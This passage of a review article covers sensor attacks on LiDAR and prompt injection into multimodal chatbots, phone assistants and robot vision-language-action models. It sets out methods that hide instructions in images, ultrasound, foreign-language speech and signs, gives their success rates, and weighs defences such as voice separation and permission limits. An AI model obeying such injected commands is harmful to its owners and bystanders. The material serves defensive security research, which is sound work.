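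A gradual response makes this kind of attack less rewarding. The car could slow down gently after a brief disagreement and stop in a safe place only if the problem continues. It would still have to brake at once for an obstacle that a trusted sensor detects nearby. The attacker could still slow traffic, but could not cause an emergency stop with every flash of a laser.

### Recovering jammed LiDAR data

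The system may be able to remove the false signal and keep using the sensor. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) developed PULSAR-Net to reconstruct LiDAR point clouds under high-frequency laser jamming, which scatters the points at random.

For every shot, a LiDAR records the full waveform, which is how the incoming light varies over time. It normally keeps only the strongest peak. During jamming, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the waveform still contains the weaker reflection from the real object.

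Many modern LiDARs also fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the LiDAR, so the same false pulses reach all the receivers at the same time. Real reflections arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances, so matching arrival times across the receivers are suspicious.

PULSAR-Net uses a neural network to label each part of the waveform as background, a real reflection or an attack pulse. It deletes the attack pulses and uses the strongest remaining peak to calculate the distance. Yoshida and colleagues trained it on simulated attacks added to KITTI and nuScenes. With at least four lasers firing together, it placed 83% to 90% of the points within 0.5 m of their original positions. Without a defence, about 3% were that close. Subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms recovered at most 45%, because it left some attack pulses in place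 and weakened real reflections.

The team then jammed a real full-waveform LiDAR that they had developed with a manufacturer. The test data contained 700 frames and 3,106 labelled vehicles. With the best of three object detectors, PULSAR-Net restored about 92% of the vehicles that jamming had erased in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h.

In the stationary tests, detection after reconstruction was as good as without an attack. The best detector's average precision was 67.1 before jamming, zero during it and 69.4 after reconstruction. The driving tests had no attack-free recordings, so it is unclear how much of their lower recovery rate comes from motion and how much from more difficult scenes.

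PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving, but it ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. The researchers suggest running it only when a simpler detector reports jamming. PULSAR-Net also needs the full waveform, which LiDARs normally discard, so a software update might not be enough to add it to an existing vehicle.

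## Instructions injected into language models and robots

Another sensor can expose a false obstacle in LiDAR data because the obstacle contradicts the scene, but a hidden command may not contradict anything the sensors measure. If an attacker uses ultrasound to tell a household robot to throw away the papers on a desk, the camera and LiDAR still show the desk and papers correctly. Their data does not conflict with the command, because the command contains no claim about the desk or papers.

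Signal injection is more dangerous when a language model processes the sensor data, because words in a sound or an image can change the model's goal, whereas a false LiDAR point can affect only what a perception model detects.

### Truth and authority

A system that takes orders from its surroundings has to establish whether a reading is true and also whether its source may give orders.

Comparing a robot's microphone and camera recordings can show whether someone spoke, but not whether that person was allowed to give the command. Suppose a guest at a party tells a household robot to open the safe, which the owner never allowed the guest to do. The guest's lip movements match the voice, so the check correctly finds no conflict. If an attacker instead sent the same command by ultrasound while everyone was silent, nobody's lips would move, and the check could expose the fake.

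Language models receive instructions and data in the same form, which makes it hard to ensure that they follow only instructions from authorised sources. A multimodal model, which accepts images or sound as well as text, converts every input into lists of numbers and processes them as one sequence. A sentence in a photograph can therefore influence the model much as a sentence from the user does. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model processes.

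Most research on attacks against multimodal models concerns images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) summarises 65 studies in detail, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

### Images and sounds that carry instructions

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. In their scenario, an attacker emails an image or puts a sound clip on a website, and an innocent user then asks a chatbot about it.

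The researchers attacked two open-source chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Writing a command in the image or adding a spoken one to the recording did not work on either. They also considered giving an image the same internal representation as a written command, but these chatbots took their image and text encoders from different models, whose outputs were too far apart for this to work. Adversarial illusions do something similar in networks with a shared representation.

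What worked was to optimise a change δ to the image or sound x so as to minimise

L(M(q, x + δ), y)

where M is the chatbot, q is a question the user is likely to ask, y is the text the attacker wants as the reply, and L measures how far the actual reply is from y. This is the method behind adversarial examples, with a whole sentence as the target instead of a label. In one case, the user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound, and it replied with a phishing message.

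In a second version of the attack, the altered image makes the chatbot include an instruction in its first reply. Chatbots process the earlier conversation along with each new question, so the instruction stays in the input and affects later replies. One such image made LLaVA talk like a pirate.

The chatbots could follow the hidden instruction and still answer questions about the altered images correctly, so a check comparing their descriptions with the images would have found nothing wrong.

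Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their examples proofs of concept and report no success rates. They needed full knowledge of the models, which were small, and did not limit how visible the changes could be. The injected instruction also appeared in the chatbot's first reply, where the user could read it.

### Text hidden in photographs

Later models read text in images much better, so an attacker no longer has to optimise anything against the model's internals. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions on photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, and submitted the images to GPT-4-turbo. An attack succeeded if the model produced the attacker's chosen text instead of describing the photograph.

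With large, bright purple text, the attack succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on which of 12 wordings was used. Anyone would notice such text, so the researchers then tried to hide it. When they shrank it, 38% of attempts succeeded at the largest of five small sizes and none at the smallest.

They also tried to match the colour of the text to its background:

- Adjusting every pixel of the text separately hid it best, but the success rate never exceeded 10%.
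- Matching each letter to the patch behind it raised the best result to 25%.
- Using one colour, slightly brighter than the average of a large plain area, gave 41%. Adding an instruction to ignore the objects in the photograph raised this to 64%.

Text that blends in well enough for people to miss it is thus also harder for the model to read. This helps defenders, because an ordinary text recognition program should also be able to read text that the model can read. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest scanning images for hidden text, or giving the model a cleaned-up description instead of the image, but they tested neither defence.

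The 64% figure may be higher than it would be in real use, because GPT-4-turbo received only the photograph and no user question, so no genuine instruction competed with the hidden text. The paper measures how much the text changes the image but does not report whether people noticed it.

An attacker can also put the text in the physical world. *CHAI* (2025) describes attacks in which signs mislead drones and vehicles that use such models. In one scenario, a drone needs an emergency landing site, and a sign on a crowded roof steers it there.

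A consistency check could expose a sign that falsely said the roof was empty, because the camera image would show people there. But a sign that only told the drone to land would contain no claim for the sensor data to contradict. The camera would have recorded a real sign correctly, and a LiDAR would confirm that the sign was there.

### Speaking over the user

AI assistants on phones can now open apps, send messages and make payments in response to speech. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if an attacker plays a second command while the owner is talking to one.

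The researchers wrote 200 pairs of instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker, and combined each pair in ten ways. Some methods make the attacker's command inaudible, and some distort it to resemble noise. Others use ordinary speech that the owner may not follow because it is very fast or in another language. They also boosted the attacker's audio and worded the command like a notice that the task had changed.

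The tests covered 11 models in a sandbox with simulated tools, where no command could do real harm. Another language model helped judge whether each model had followed the attacker's instructions, which may have introduced some errors. On average, 49.4% of attacks succeeded.

The table shows six of the ten methods. The last column gives the success rate with the researchers' own defence, called CADV.

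| Method | What a person nearby might hear | Success without defence | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech on an ultrasonic carrier | Nothing | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Other very high frequencies | Little or nothing | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Pulses | Brief noises | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | Speech they may not understand | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Dialect | Speech they may not understand | 56.2% | 18.8% |
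| Whispering | Faint speech | 5.8% | 0.6% |

A foreign-language command, which is ordinary sound and not signal injection, was almost as effective as an ultrasonic one. Blocking ultrasound at the microphone would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 69.1% of cases, the highest rate of the 11 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 27.0%, but it also carried out only 42% of the user's own commands when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing each model's rate of following the attacker by its rate of carrying out the user's commands gives about 74% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for Flash-Lite. By this rough measure, Flash-Lite appears more resistant mostly because it has difficulty following any spoken command.

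Under attack, the average share of user commands that the models completed also fell from 76% to 25%, so an owner might notice that something had gone wrong, though perhaps too late.

*Tests with real sound.* The main results come from digitally mixed audio. In a physical test at half a metre, the average success rate was 69% when the attacker's speaker pointed straight at the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. A foreign-language command succeeded in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four distances between 2 and 5 m, but 12 combinations are too few to estimate a success rate.

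The researchers then asked 20 volunteers from their laboratory to use a Doubao AI phone without telling them when an attack would occur. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands. Few volunteers noticed anything during these commands, but they noticed the pulses much more often. In a separate demonstration, a hidden command made the phone share its owner's live location and send the link to the attacker.

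### Comparing the voices in a recording

CADV looks for a second speaker in the recording:

1. A neural network separates the recording into a main voice and a weaker one.
2. If the weaker voice is loud enough to matter, a second network compares the two voices.
3. If they seem to belong to different people, a speech recogniser transcribes the weaker one.
4. If the transcript contains meaningful words, CADV blocks the command.

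Across all ten methods, CADV reduced the average success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%. On the one model where Liu and colleagues compared defences, CADV worked better than two kinds of written warning in the model's instructions. They attribute the difference to timing, since a written warning takes effect only after the model has received the mixed audio.

CADV wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of harmless commands recorded with the background noise of a station, street, bus or park, but 14% with the noise of a cafeteria and 35% with that of a meeting. A colleague talking in a meeting is a real second speaker using meaningful words, and CADV cannot determine whether that person is addressing the phone.

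CADV cannot recognise the owner's voice either. It treats the stronger voice as the user's, so it will probably miss a command an attacker plays while the owner is silent, because there is no second voice to compare. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk from replayed and cloned voices but leave tests against these adaptive attacks to future work.

### Robots that take spoken instructions

Vision-language-action models bring the same weakness to robots. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts that these models share. A visual encoder converts camera images into features, a language model combines the features with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movements. The language model gives the robot much of its flexibility but also makes it vulnerable to prompt injection.

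In simplified form, the model chooses the movement at time t as

aₜ = π(vₜ, sₜ, l)

where vₜ is the camera image, sₜ contains the joint readings and l is the instruction. Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency can compare vₜ with sₜ because both depend on where the arm is. No such comparison works reliably for l, because neither the image nor the joint readings determine what the user wants.

A robot's errors are also harder to undo than a chatbot's. Li and colleagues point out that no content filter can reverse a harmful movement, and that one early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. A safety check that takes too long may be useless even if it is correct.

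In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection in a simulator by adding text to the instructions given to OpenVLA, an open-source model. One kind of text, added after the genuine instruction, made the simulated robot fail 69% of the tasks in one group. The text was added digitally, so the tests do not show whether an attacker could inject it through a robot's microphone.

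### Attacking a robot's cameras and microphone

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested attacks using physical signals on four vision-language-action models. Six attacks targeted the cameras and two the microphone. The attackers had no knowledge of the models' inner workings.

Physical experiments are slow, so the researchers used a method they call "Real-Sim-Real":

1. They aimed signals at real sensors and recorded the effects. For several camera attacks, they instead used effects that earlier studies had documented.
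2. They added these effects to the images and instructions in LIBERO, the robot simulator, with three strengths for each camera attack.
3. They ran the four models on four groups of tasks to find out which attacks did the most damage.
4. They used the settings from the simulator to attack a real robot arm.

One of the two microphone attacks drowned out the user's instruction with ultrasonic noise, which the simulator represented by removing the instruction. The other added a false command to ignore the task and stay still.

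The table shows the share of tasks completed in the simulator, averaged over the four groups, followed by the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm. The camera attacks in the simulator are at full strength.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser that blinds the camera | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
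| Projected light | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic interference that splices images together | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound that blurs the image | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False command added | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

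The real arm dropped objects, picked up the wrong ones, hit its surroundings or moved erratically.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the simulated and physical results agree closely, which is true for the false commands but not for several camera attacks, whose effects the simulator greatly underestimated. Projected light barely affected three of the models in simulation, but on the real arm those models succeeded in only 2 of 30 trials under it. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the real task was different and the researchers had trained the models for it on just one hour of demonstrations.

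A false command leaves the images intact, unlike the camera attacks, which made them unusable or misleading. It still reduced the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT to 2%, although this model did best in the simulator without an attack and was fairly robust to most of the camera attacks. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that lets the instruction influence how it processes images. As with the phone assistants, a greater ability to follow instructions made the model easier to hijack.

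### Why some robots ignored the false command

π₀-FAST completed as many simulated tasks with the false command as without it. This does not make it secure. Lu and colleagues suggest that π₀ and π₀-FAST may have memorised which actions belong to which scene. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites other tests in which robot models kept to visually familiar behaviour after the instruction had changed. A robot that ignores an attacker for this reason may also ignore its owner.

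However, memorised scenes cannot explain the whole result. In one of the four groups, every task starts from the same scene, so only the instruction shows which task the robot should do. π₀-FAST completed 7% of these tasks without any instruction and 81% when the genuine instruction was followed by the false command. It must therefore have used the genuine instruction and disregarded the false command.

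One possible reason is that the training demonstrations show a robot carrying out tasks, so the model never learned what to do when told to stay still. A false command to do a different but familiar task might work better. The study used only one false command and counted completed tasks, so it does not show how easily an attacker could make these robots perform a chosen action.

### Training on attacked images

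In the same study, Lu and colleagues tested adversarial training by retraining the models on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained one of the six camera attacks at a random strength.

This training helped most against blur. At medium strength, the blur attack had reduced OpenVLA's success rate to almost zero in every group of simulated tasks. After training, the rate was between 46% and 67% in three groups and 8% in the fourth, which consists of longer tasks. With spliced images, success rates were still only between 0% and 36%, and projected light caused nearly as much harm as before. Success rates without an attack fell by about 3% on average.

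The researchers report these results only for the simulator, on the same six kinds of attack they used for training. A new kind of interference might be harder to resist, and the difference between the simulated and physical results is another reason for caution.

The training did not cover false commands, and the same approach would be hard to apply to them. A model can learn to work around blur because a blurred image looks wrong, but a clear false command may use exactly the words the owner would use on another day. A model that learned to ignore those words would also ignore the owner's real commands.

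In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) trained robot models to keep their attention on the gripper and the target object despite printed patches designed to draw it away. In 2,000 trials with real robots, this raised the average success rate under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%. The patches are adversarial examples, so the result does not show how well the method would work against a laser or ultrasound. The method also does not protect against false commands.

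### Matching defences to the two questions

Defences against false readings and defences against unauthorised orders have developed unevenly:

| Defence | Question it addresses | Where researchers have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the camera image with joint readings | Truth | Patches, in a simulator and on a real arm |
| Training on attacked images | Truth | Six camera attacks, in a simulator |
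| Protecting the model's attention | Truth | Patches, in a simulator and on real robots |
| Matching a voice to the wearer's vibrations | Both | Ordinary and garbled speech from 18 people |
| Comparing overlapping voices | Authority, in part | Ten audio attacks, mainly with digital mixing |
| Confirmation before an action | Authority | Not measured in the studies above |
| Limits on permissions | Authority | Not measured in the studies above |

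*Source authentication* is meant to establish who gave a command. VAuth, described earlier, does this well for speech because it links the command to the body of the person wearing the sensor. It would reject both an ultrasonic command and a spoken command from the guest who wants to open the safe.

The simplest rule for text in images is that nothing the camera records counts as an order. A robot could still read a warning sign and take it into account, but only orders from the owner's microphone or app could change its task. Liu and colleagues recommend training models to rank instructions by source, but did not measure how well this works. The rule is hard to guarantee while the model processes all its inputs as one sequence. A more reliable design would keep the model from starting certain actions unless separate software confirms that the order came from an approved source.

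Confirmation should use a channel that the attacker does not control. If the phone accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker can inject that too, whereas a button on the screen requires someone to touch the phone.

If CADV asked for confirmation instead of blocking commands, someone in a meeting would have to confirm about a third of their genuine commands. Requests this frequent would soon become a nuisance, and people may stop reading what they approve. This is a reason to ask for confirmation only before risky actions.

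A robot cannot ask the operator for approval before each movement, but it can display its instruction before it starts. In the physical tests by Lu and colleagues, a speech recogniser converted the command into text before the model received it. If the robot had displayed that text, the operator could have seen the added sentence. This would not help if the false command arrived after the operator had approved the task, unless the robot asked for approval again whenever the instruction changed.

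*Limits on permissions* reduce the damage when both the model and the owner miss an attack. An assistant without access to the phone's location cannot reveal it, whatever command it receives. For a robot, separate software could limit speed, force and the area the arm may enter. These limits also help against false camera images, because they restrict the robot's movement regardless of what prompted it. They depend on accurate measurements of that movement, which is one reason to protect the joint sensors.

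Permission limits cannot stop an attacker from misusing an action the robot needs for its normal work. For example, every robot must be able to stop, and the false command in *Phantom Menace* required only that ability.
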